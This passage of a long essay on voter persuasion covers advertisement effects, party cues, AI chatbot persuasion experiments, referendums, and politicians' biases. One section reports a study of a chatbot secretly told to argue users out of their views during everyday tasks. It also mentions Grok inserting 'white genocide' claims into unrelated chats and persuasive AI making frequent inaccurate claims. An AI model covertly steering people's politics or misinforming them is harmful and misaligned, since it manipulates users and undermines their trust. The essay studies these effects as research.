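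Effects this small can still matter to a rich campaign in a close race. Hewitt et al. (2024) find that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade, that experiments help campaigns choose among them, and that the gains go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the best advertisements widely.

The effect of an advertisement may also fade before anyone votes. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, worked with the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, in January 2006. They randomised when his television advertisements would start in each of 18 media markets and how often they would run, while a telephone poll reached about 1,000 voters a day. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by a research network for randomised trials, the advertisements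 raised Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. Most of the gain had gone, though a modest lasting effect is possible, since the interval Kalla and Broockman list for the later figure runs from about −3 to +2.6.

### Following party leaders

Party loyalty makes voters resist the other side's advertisements, but it can also make them easy for their own side to lead. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported that American students judged an invented welfare policy almost entirely by which party he said supported it, rather than by its content or their own ideology. The students denied that the party's position had influenced them, but thought it would influence other people.

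In a 2019 study, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told participants about real statements by Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. They reported that strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him in either direction, becoming more favourable to a liberal policy when told that he backed it.

Both studies compared different groups of people, so neither shows individuals dropping a position they had already stated. Two other studies do. David Broockman and Daniel Butler had American state legislators write to constituents who disagreed with them about an issue. They reported in 2017 that constituents often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. In Denmark, Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard were surveying the same people repeatedly when a party suddenly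 reversed its position on two major welfare issues. Its supporters' opinions moved immediately and substantially toward the new position, including among those who had previously opposed it.

People still respond to arguments when they know their party leader's position, though. In 2023 Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand reported an experiment with 4,531 Americans on 24 policy issues, in which some participants read an argument for a policy and some learned that their party's leader opposed it. The leader's position often had more influence than the argument. But the argument was about as persuasive whether or not people knew the leader's position, as if they had added the two together. Little and Nunnari's experiments on ballot measures are consistent with this, since endorsements had no more influence when people saw them before the arguments.

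Someone who trusts a party and knows little about unemployment benefits may be right to treat the party's change of position as evidence about the policy, though like any voting shortcut this can lead many people to make the same mistake. If leaders can create support for a policy by announcing it, their claim to speak for the public is also weaker, because they cannot cite that support as proof that the public wanted the policy.

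### Conversations with AI

AI chatbots have moved opinion much further than advertisements did in the 2016 experiments. The figures are easy to misread because some studies report how far the average answer moves on a 100-point scale, while others report how many more people support a policy. In one experiment described below, the same conversation moved the average answer by about 12% of the scale's length and support for a policy by 21 percentage points.

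*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) provides the broadest evidence, with 76,977 responses from British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Average shifts for the most advanced models ranged from 8.6 to 11.8 points.

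A 200-word message written by the model GPT-4o produced most of this effect, moving opinion by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation with the same model. Using personal details about the participant added less than half a point. Asking the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. When the researchers combined the most effective model, instructions and training, they estimated an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

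Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though other experiments have found that conversation helps.

Opinions of presidential candidates moved less than opinions on policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also published in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the main candidates before elections in three countries. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that in the United States a six-minute conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

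Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign material in two experiments with 19,145 participants. A chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that state residents pay, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video, but the researchers took the video figure from an earlier study and adjusted it to fit their sample. They measured all outcomes immediately afterwards.

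Skilled human persuaders also do worse than AI in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than the canvassers did and 8.2 points more than the members of the public did.

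The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its replies. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so the test can't show whether length, speed or content mattered most to the AI's advantage. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. They also found that conversations citing more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

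AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

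In all these experiments, people agreed to talk about politics or a charity. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to insert its arguments into conversations about other things. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok briefly inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into discussions of baseball and sinus treatment, but the claims were so out of place that they were widely noticed.

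Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version instructed to argue, whenever the subject could come up naturally, against the participant's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The others kept the ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks later, a randomly chosen subset of those with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

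| | Effect size (d) | Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (95% interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was weak mainly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

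Even among people whom the covert argument reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity cannot explain the whole gap. When the altered chatbot mentioned basic income, it wrote about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People also answered the survey straight after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert mention. Among those who had a natural opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099.

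The experiment therefore shows that a covert campaign can't include much argument without drawing attention to itself. It doesn't show that hiding the aim of an argument makes it less persuasive. Even with so little argument, participants rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. A company could perhaps have a larger effect by arguing harder, or by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, but the risk of discovery would be greater.

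### How much of the effect survives outside the experiment

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most AI experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to read and reply. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, also observe that most research on AI persuasion depends on requiring participants to see the messages. The experiments also tend to measure opinions within minutes of the exchange.

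Few people seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote.

Some of the change in opinion does last, and AI appears to leave a longer trace than television advertising:

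| Form of persuasion | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements in Texas | 4.7 percentage points | About zero after a week |
| Conversation with a chatbot about social media (Velez and colleagues) | d = 0.17 | d = 0.10 after three weeks |
| Conversation with GPT-4o on British issues | About 9 points on a 100-point scale | 36% to 42% of the effect after a month |
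| Conversation with AI, 2026 experiments | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Conversation with a human, 2026 experiments | 7.3 points on a 100-point scale | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months |

The last human figure is indistinguishable from zero, and the effect on donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when researchers gave people a new chance to donate. But the remaining 1.9 points are hard to attribute to politeness or inattention, since participants had no reason to keep pleasing the researchers months afterwards.

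If a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have a conversation like the open one about basic income a month before a vote, and 40% of the 21-point effect remained, support would change by about 0.4 percentage points, before any reply from the other side. The 5% is the only invented figure, and it matters most. If people came to discuss every vote with a chatbot, and most of the chatbots favoured the same side, the effect could decide many elections.

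### Why voters seem both stubborn and easily led

The two complaints contradict each other much less when they are applied to particular choices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a short campaign video raised support for a policy on university fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, presidential advertisements moved voting intentions by less than one point. Researchers measured both effects soon after people watched, so neither delay nor AI can explain the difference. The samples differed, but the more important difference is probably that few Americans had thought much about the fees, whereas almost everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and a party to guide them.

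People therefore tend to change their minds when an argument tells them something new and nothing else they trust settles the question. A party leader can settle it, which is why opinions on policy can change quickly while party loyalty stays the same. This is roughly how a sensible person with limited time would behave, but it still leaves the public vulnerable to persuasion on obscure subjects, particularly if only one side has the money to make its case. A later section covers referendum campaigns.

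*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that people became less confident in their views after conversations in which an AI argued against them, with effects lasting up to 21 days, but did not become more confident when it argued in their favour. This suggests that a chatbot that agrees with its users entrenches their views less than critics fear.

Anyone who argues for taking decisions away from voters because they both ignore evidence and are easily swayed has to say which decisions. If voters ignore good evidence about candidates, campaigns will also struggle to mislead them about candidates. If voters respond to a few minutes of argument about a policy, better information could improve their judgement of it, but false information could make it worse.

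### When persuasion becomes manipulation

People's opinions can shift a lot without manipulation. Cass Sunstein has proposed that influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection. By that standard, most of the AI persuasion in these experiments was fairly ordinary argument. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* attributes the effects in both December 2025 studies more to accumulated factual claims than to psychological manipulation.

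True information can help people vote as they would if they knew more. The campaign that wrote to selected voters about its opponent's unpopular position changed votes by telling them something they cared about. This doesn't prove that voters are easily led, because every successful lesson also changes minds by informing people. True claims can still mislead if the speaker leaves out opposing evidence, and instructing a chatbot to persuade encourages that omission.

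False claims are a more serious problem, because people often can't recognise them. In the 2025 British experiments, 19% of the AI's claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, and the figure was about 30% in the conditions designed to be most persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive.

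Lying did not make the AI more persuasive, however. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better than when told to use facts and evidence. The most persuasive instructions and training seem to have produced falsehoods as a by-product of producing more claims. Honest persuaders are therefore at no great disadvantage, but they cannot count on the audience to penalise a rival who invents things. Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

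Concealment is also wrong because it denies people the chance to discount a message from someone with an interest in the result. In the choice-blindness experiments, the altered questionnaires hid from participants that anyone was trying to influence them. But disclosure may not weaken a message much. In Velez and colleagues' open conversation, participants rated the chatbot as far more biased than one that discussed an unrelated subject, yet they still moved towards its position. Studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that labelling a message as written by AI does not make it less persuasive.

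None of these experiments measured whether people ended up acting against their own interests. A choice can help or harm the person who makes it, whether they were persuaded by honest argument or by deception. The basic income study offers some indirect evidence. Its chatbot argued against each person's existing view, and both supporters and opponents moved away from their original positions. Unless all of them had started with a view that went against their own interests, some must have moved further from the policy that would suit them. To find out how many, researchers would have to let people hear the best reply to the chatbot, give them time to think, and see which view they kept.

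## Records of referendums and ballot measures

Many ballot measures concern obscure policies, on which voters are easiest to persuade, so their votes depend a lot on what they pick up during the campaign.

### Five rival insurance measures

In November 1988 Californians voted on 29 propositions, five of them competing plans for insurance reform. Two came from the insurance industry, one from trial lawyers, one from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and one from a state legislator working with an insurance executive. The campaigns spent more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the insurers' side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*. Some of the insurers' money went to organisations that looked like consumer groups, which made it harder to tell which interests supported which measures.

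Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed 339 people leaving polling stations in Los Angeles County. He tested whether they knew which propositions would do four things, such as give discounts to good drivers. He also checked whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each proposition. His benchmark was the group that scored well on the test and knew the industry's position. The table shows how many percentage points the other groups' votes were from the benchmark.

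| Proposition and sponsor | Low score, knew industry's position | High score, did not know it | Low score, did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101, legislator and insurance executive | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103, Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104, insurance industry | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106, insurance industry | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

Poorly informed voters who knew what the insurers wanted voted almost exactly like the benchmark group. Those who did not know differed from that group by 27.5 points on average. Knowing the insurers' position seems to have mattered more than knowing what the propositions contained.

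The match is less impressive than it looks because the test was too easy. It gave points for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone ticking boxes at random had about an even chance of counting as well informed. If each correct tick instead adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, the poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position are about six points from the benchmark on average, and those who did not know it are still about 26 points away. The shortcut still looks useful, but, as in other surveys of political knowledge, voters who knew the insurers' position may have differed from the rest in other ways.

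The insurers' positions were a good guide because voters could easily guess the insurers' motive. Californians passed only Nader's measure, despite what the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* called a "barrage of negative advertising". Voters may not always have such a guide. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) used a formal model and laboratory experiments to show that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can choose the option that leads to the result they like least. Groups with unpopular aims therefore have good reason to conceal who they are by using a friendlier name.

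### Voting against a stated preference

Lupia compared voters with one another but did not check whether they voted for what they wanted. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, tried to check this for California's Proposition 7 of 2008, which would have required utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. They interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego. Early in the interview, they asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if bills went up, and about eight minutes later, how they had voted.

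Overall, 26.4% of the sample had voted against their stated preference. Mismatches were more common among those who wanted more renewable energy, 35.7% of whom voted no, than among those who did not, 12.5% of whom voted yes. These figures imply that about 60% of the sample favoured the goal but only about 44% voted for the measure. If the mismatches were mistakes, they were enough to defeat the measure within the sample despite clear majority support for its goal.

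Many of the votes that supporters of renewable energy cast against Proposition 7 may not have been mistakes. Several environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, opposed the measure as badly drafted, and a supporter of renewable energy could sensibly have followed their advice. Better educated and more politically knowledgeable voters were also more likely to vote no. Burnett and colleagues reply that if the measure was bad policy, the supporters of renewable energy who voted yes must have been wrong instead. But people who want cleaner power can reasonably disagree about whether a flawed law is better than none.

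Voters who knew the measure's basic facts, or knew that the utilities opposed it, voted no more consistently with their preferences than voters who knew nothing about it. This is compatible with Lupia's result, because two groups can vote alike even if neither is especially good at voting for what it wants. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from knowledge, since only 2.4% of voters answered all three knowledge questions correctly.

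Petitpas and Sciarini report a more detailed test in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (2025). They interviewed a new group of people on each of the last 40 days before two Californian votes on sports betting in 2022 and two Swiss votes in 2023. Each person rated three arguments for the measure and three against, without being told which side had made them, and then said how they would vote or had voted. The researchers counted a vote as consistent if it matched the balance of that person's ratings.

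| Measure | Consistent votes | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss climate law | 56% | 59.1% yes |
| Swiss minimum tax on large companies | 44% | 78.5% yes |
| California Proposition 26, betting in Native American casinos | 38% | 67% no |
| California Proposition 27, online betting | 60% | 82.3% no |

These percentages make voters look more confused than they were. Petitpas and Sciarini counted as inconsistent everyone whose ratings nearly balanced and the few who were still undecided, though neither group was voting against a clear view. The percentages are also averages over the whole period, and consistency rose in all four campaigns as people learned more. Proposition 26 still had more inconsistent than consistent votes at the end. The Democratic Party took no position on it, and most of its supporters did not realise this.

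Both betting measures lost heavily, even though their campaigns cost about $400 million, a record for Californian initiatives. Spending may work better for defeating a proposal than for passing one, although these two measures were also competing with each other.

### Reasons and party loyalty in Switzerland

Swiss citizens vote on national questions three or four times a year, and the main parties campaign for one side or the other. Colombo (2016) examined 34 Swiss ballot decisions in *Justifications and Citizen Competence in Direct Democracy* and found that most voters understood arguments about the policies. About 70% could justify their choice. Motivation was strongly linked to how well voters justified their choices, and ability mattered less than she had expected.

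The choice-blindness experiments are grounds for caution about voters' stated reasons, since a voter might choose first and find a reason afterwards. But referendum voters have at least heard the arguments, and a reason that refers to what the law would do shows some understanding of the law, even if the voter thought of that reason after choosing.

*Referendum campaigns can end up convincing voters* (2017) describes a survey of 1,000 Swiss citizens at the start of two campaigns, on asylum law and company taxation, and again after the votes. Arguments and party positions both influenced the vote, but people also tended to adjust their opinion of the arguments to match their party's. Some of the "consistent" votes in the later study may therefore reflect party loyalty. In 2025 Alessia Barbieri and the same two researchers reported that party positions had more influence than policy information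 in an experiment during a Californian campaign, mainly among people with weak opinions and strong party ties. In 2014, however, Cheryl Boudreau and Scott MacKenzie had found that Californians moved away from their party's position when given substantial information that conflicted with it.

Nai (2015), in *The Maze and the Mirror*, found that poorly informed Swiss voters could largely vote correctly by their own standards if they used shortcuts, but that accuracy was lower in more intensive campaigns. This can be consistent with the finding that voters become more consistent as a campaign goes on, because Nai compared different votes rather than different days before the same vote. Parties also spend most on contested and difficult issues, on which people might have made more mistakes anyway.

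*Correct Voting in Direct Legislation* examined three Swiss votes held on the same day in November 2009 and found that most voters chose what they really preferred. Unlike in San Diego, knowledge of the particular proposal was the best predictor of whether they did. Swiss studies have found more competent voting than Californian ones, but the Swiss voters had more practice, shorter ballots and clearer advice from parties.

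### Ireland votes twice on one treaty

In June 2008 Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, with 53.4% voting no (Atikcan, 2015, *Ireland*). *Political knowledge and campaign effects in the 2008 Irish referendum* (Elkink and Sinnott, 2015) concluded that misunderstandings of the treaty played an important part in the result. One widespread belief was that the treaty would bring conscription into a European army. In a survey the government commissioned afterwards, 42% of No voters gave a lack of knowledge or information as a reason for their choice.

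The errors mostly favoured the treaty's opponents because the government had to defend a long technical document, while opponents could pick out single clauses and, in some cases, encourage false beliefs about them. Elkink, Quinlan and Sinnott (2011) point out in *Voting behaviour in the 2009 Irish referendum on the Lisbon Treaty* that supporters had fewer opportunities to spread misunderstandings that would help them. The main parties agreed on the treaty, so voters who normally chose between those parties got little help from party labels.

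Other member states then gave Ireland legal guarantees on abortion, neutrality and taxation. In October 2009, 67% voted for the treaty. Elkink and colleagues found people's attitudes to European integration shaped this second vote more than their understanding of the details did. The economy had also collapsed by then, which makes it hard to tell whether correcting the errors reversed the result. Unemployment had more than doubled, from 5.5% to 12.9%, and many people hoped the European Union would offer some protection. The government was extremely unpopular, so the result is hard to explain as a verdict on its performance.

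Some No campaigners had used the slogan "If you don't know, vote no". This rule has some merit for uncertain voters, because a country can usually reconsider a proposal it has rejected but may find a treaty hard to leave. The first vote also led member states to drop a plan to shrink the European Commission, the Union's executive, so Ireland kept a permanent seat on it. But if uncertain voters routinely vote no, opponents of any change can win by causing confusion.

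### Long ballots and the pull of the status quo

Tired voters also favour leaving things as they are. The economists Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson showed this in 2016 with a natural experiment in San Diego County. Voters across the county faced the same state propositions, but these came later, sometimes much later, on ballots that listed more local contests first.

The more decisions voters had already made on a ballot, the more often they skipped a question or voted no. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that without this fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. That is a large effect for something unrelated to the proposals. It is also one of the easier problems to solve, because a state can put fewer questions on each ballot or vary their order.

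Swiss evidence is more reassuring. In *Overstrained Citizens?*, Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019) studied more than 3,500 national and cantonal propositions. People knew less about national questions when they also had to vote on many cantonal ones, but the researchers found no consistent sign that the extra propositions made other aspects of decision-making worse. Swiss voters rarely face anything like California's 29 propositions, and they usually receive their voting papers by post weeks in advance.

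Voters' preference for the status quo also has limits. Swiss voters approved the company tax by a huge margin, although only about half of party supporters knew their party's recommendation by the end of the campaign. When most of the political establishment backs a technical change, uncertain voters may treat that agreement as a reason to vote yes.

### Testing the question

Every voter sees the wording of a referendum question, so British officials test it in advance. In 2015 the government proposed to ask, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Electoral Commission, the elections watchdog, tested the question in interviews and group discussions with members of the public. Some participants felt the question favoured staying in, because it mentioned only that option and made it the "Yes" answer. The Commission recommended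 adding "or leave the European Union" and changing the answers to "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". Parliament agreed, and Leave won the June 2016 referendum with 51.9% of the vote.

Nobody knows whether the original question would have changed that result. Interviews are good at uncovering confusion. In 2013, for example, the Commission found that an earlier draft misled people who did not know the country was already a member. But small shifts are hard to measure through interviews. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, researchers would have to show each wording to nearly 10,000 people, and even then those people would not yet have been through the campaign.

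A campaign can cancel the effect of wording. Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan reported in 2015 that, in a survey experiment, describing the same ballot measure differently changed how many people supported it, but the effect disappeared when people also learned which well-known groups were for and against it. Wording probably made less difference to Britain's vote on Europe, after months of constant coverage, than it would to an obscure local bond issue. In a 2011 study of more than 1,200 American ballot questions, Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey found that voters more often skipped those written in complex language.

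### Spending when voters decide

If voters' errors were large and mostly in the same direction, governments that consult voters directly should have noticeably different policies from those that don't. The most studied of these policies is public spending. In some Swiss cantons, new spending above a certain amount must go to a popular vote. Lars Feld and John Matsusaka compared cantons between 1980 and 1998 and reported in 2003 that this rule reduced spending by about 19%.

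Cantons with such rules may simply have more people who dislike high taxes. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann tried to allow for this in 2011 by collecting records back to 1890 and following cantons as they adopted or dropped the rule. They estimated a 12% reduction, which is smaller than earlier estimates but still substantial.

Direct democracy has raised public spending in some times and places and lowered it in others. Matsusaka found that American states that allow citizens' initiatives spent more than other states in the first half of the twentieth century, but about 4% less in its last decades. In 2017 Zareh Asatryan and colleagues reported that popular votes increased spending in Bavarian towns. This pattern is hard to explain by a fixed bias in voters' judgement, which should push spending the same way everywhere. The pattern fits better with the idea that direct votes correct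 politicians who spend more or less than the public wants.

More direct evidence for that idea is mixed. Matsusaka compared state laws with majority opinion on ten issues and reported in 2010 that they matched 59% of the time overall, and noticeably more often in states with initiatives. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips covered more policies in 2012 and found that initiatives had little effect on how often law matched opinion. Both studies measure whether the majority gets what it wants, not whether what it wants is good for it.

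### When the majority harms itself

Referendums on adding fluoride to drinking water are a clearer case of voters harming themselves. In the 1950s and 1960s, when few people used fluoride toothpaste, fluoridation was a cheap way to prevent a great deal of tooth decay. Opponents called it poison or a communist plot. American towns held hundreds of referendums on it in those decades, and voters rejected it in about 60% of them. Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal reported in 1969 that cities were much more likely to adopt fluoridation when officials made the decision themselves.

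Part of that difference may arise because officials had most reason to call a vote in cities where opposition was already strong. Some opponents also objected in principle to medicating people without their consent, an objection that dental studies could not settle. Still, those who voted no because they feared poisoning got worse teeth for themselves and their children and gained nothing in return. People who argue that bias distorts votes would expect this kind of mistake, and officials seem to have avoided it more often.

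### When the majority harms a minority

A majority can also vote as it intends and still harm other people. In November 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters backed a ban on building minarets, one of three proposals on the ballot. If most voters chose what they really preferred, better information would have done little to help Swiss Muslims.

The strongest evidence on how voters treat minorities comes from Swiss votes on citizenship applications. Until 2003, some municipalities decided individual applications by secret ballot, after sending voters a short description of each applicant. In a 2013 paper, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from richer European countries. Country of origin affected the result more than language skills, integration or economic circumstances did.

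Two rulings by Switzerland's highest court in 2003 made it possible to compare voters with politicians. The court held that rejected applicants for citizenship were entitled to reasons, which voters in a secret ballot don't give, so many municipalities had to hand the decisions to their elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019) followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009, comparing those that switched with those that did not. Naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once councils decided, an increase that would turn 20 new citizens per 1,000 foreign residents each year into about 32.

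Because the same municipalities appear before and after the change, lasting differences between places cannot explain the rise. The rise was larger for the immigrant groups that faced the most prejudice and in areas where voters were more hostile to foreigners. Councillors may have been no less prejudiced than the people who elected them, but they had to justify each rejection in writing, and a court could overturn it. A voter could reject a qualified applicant in secret and without consequence.

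Popular votes on minority rights do not always restrict them. In 1997 Barbara Gamble reported that American voters had approved 78% of the measures restricting civil rights that she examined from the previous three decades, compared with about a third of initiatives in general. The following year, Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette found that only a minority of the Swiss votes on civil rights they examined had restricted those rights. Campaigners choose which proposals reach the ballot, so we cannot infer from either study how voters would treat minorities on a typical question. In the naturalisation votes, by contrast, municipalities using the ballot held votes on applicants as they came forward, and the applicants themselves could not vote.

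## Comparisons with politicians, experts and groups

Voters and officials reached different results on fluoridation and Swiss naturalisation. Experiments allow a broader comparison, because researchers can give politicians and ordinary citizens the same task and see who is more prone to bias.

### Politicians given the same tasks

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested sitting politicians and thousands of citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and concluded that politicians are at least as prone to common biases as other people. The figures come from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

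| Task | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble in the disease problem, "saved" wording | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble in the disease problem, "die" wording | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Chose whichever economic plan the researchers called the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years instead of taking $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

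Changing the wording of the disease problem shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. Only 154 politicians did this task, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the framing effect itself could not. Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, also found a framing effect among American local politicians. Specialists may do no better. Gaines quotes Kahneman recalling that Tversky once tried the problem on public-health officials, who were also susceptible to the wording and reacted with "embarrassed silence" when they learned of it. The quoted account gives no figures for the size of the effect.

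The loan result is the only one in the table where politicians look clearly worse. The researchers call it the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. In *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018), two of them suggest that the same bias keeps governments building obsolete projects and fighting costly wars.

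The scenario is weak evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy. A government had lent $500 million to small businesses and was either $50 million or $200 million short of getting it back. Officials asked for another $100 million, which they projected would pay for itself and recover the whole shortfall. If they were right, spending $100 million would bring in $150 million or $300 million, which is a good reason to vote yes regardless of earlier losses. The larger loss also did not make politicians keener to continue, as 81% voted for the extension after it, compared with 86% after the smaller one. Politicians may simply trust officials' projections more than citizens do, which could be a weakness but is not the sunk-cost fallacy.

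Politicians and citizens both strongly favoured the status quo. One of two economic plans won support from 69% of politicians when the researchers presented it as the status quo and 34% when they presented it as the alternative. Among citizens, the figures were 68% and 40%.

Other experiments find a few differences in politicians' favour. *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, by Vis and Stolwijk, compares Dutch local politicians with university students. Both groups wrongly judged that a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank employee than to have one of those traits, but the students did so slightly more often. In an earlier experiment the paper describes, Dutch members of parliament responded to gains and losses much as students did, but were less inclined to give very small probabilities too much weight.

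In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons of how the public and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, responded to experimental treatments. The two groups responded significantly differently in only 19. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found this result fairly robust but pointed out that most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group, and such treatments cannot show whether elites are harder to influence. Of the 28 treatments that clearly affected the public, 12 had a significantly different effect on elites. That 43% is probably too high, because choosing treatments for their strong effect on the public also selects cases where chance inflated that effect. The evidence is too weak to show that elites and the public reason alike, but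 it gives no general reason to expect politicians to be less biased.

### Having to give reasons

Swiss councillors approved more citizenship applications than voters did, perhaps because they had to justify each rejection. In Denmark, however, having to give reasons made politicians more biased. City councillors and members of the public there compared a public and a private supplier of care for the elderly. Working out the percentages showed that 83% of one supplier's users were satisfied, against 75% of the other's. The table shows how many people picked the better supplier when that answer suited their views on private provision and when it didn't.

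| | Politicians | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Most unwelcome answer, no reasons required | 57% | 32% |
| Most welcome answer, no reasons required | 92% | 83% |
| Most unwelcome answer, reasons required | 44% | 47% |
| Most welcome answer, reasons required | 98% | 81% |

Politicians were more accurate than the public when neither group had to give reasons. When reasons were required, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers grew from 35 to 54 points among politicians. It shrank from 51 to 34 among the public, though this could be due to chance. The increase came from politicians who had been in office for at least five years. They may have learned to treat a request for reasons as a cue to defend their side. The Swiss councillors had to satisfy a court that could reject a bad reason, whereas nobody checked the Danish answers.

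Politicians may be no more attached to democratic rules than the public is. *Elitism versus Populism* reports that the two groups differ little in undemocratic attitudes in the United States. Local officials there seemed to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about opposing bans on its rivals.

### Whether officials know what people want

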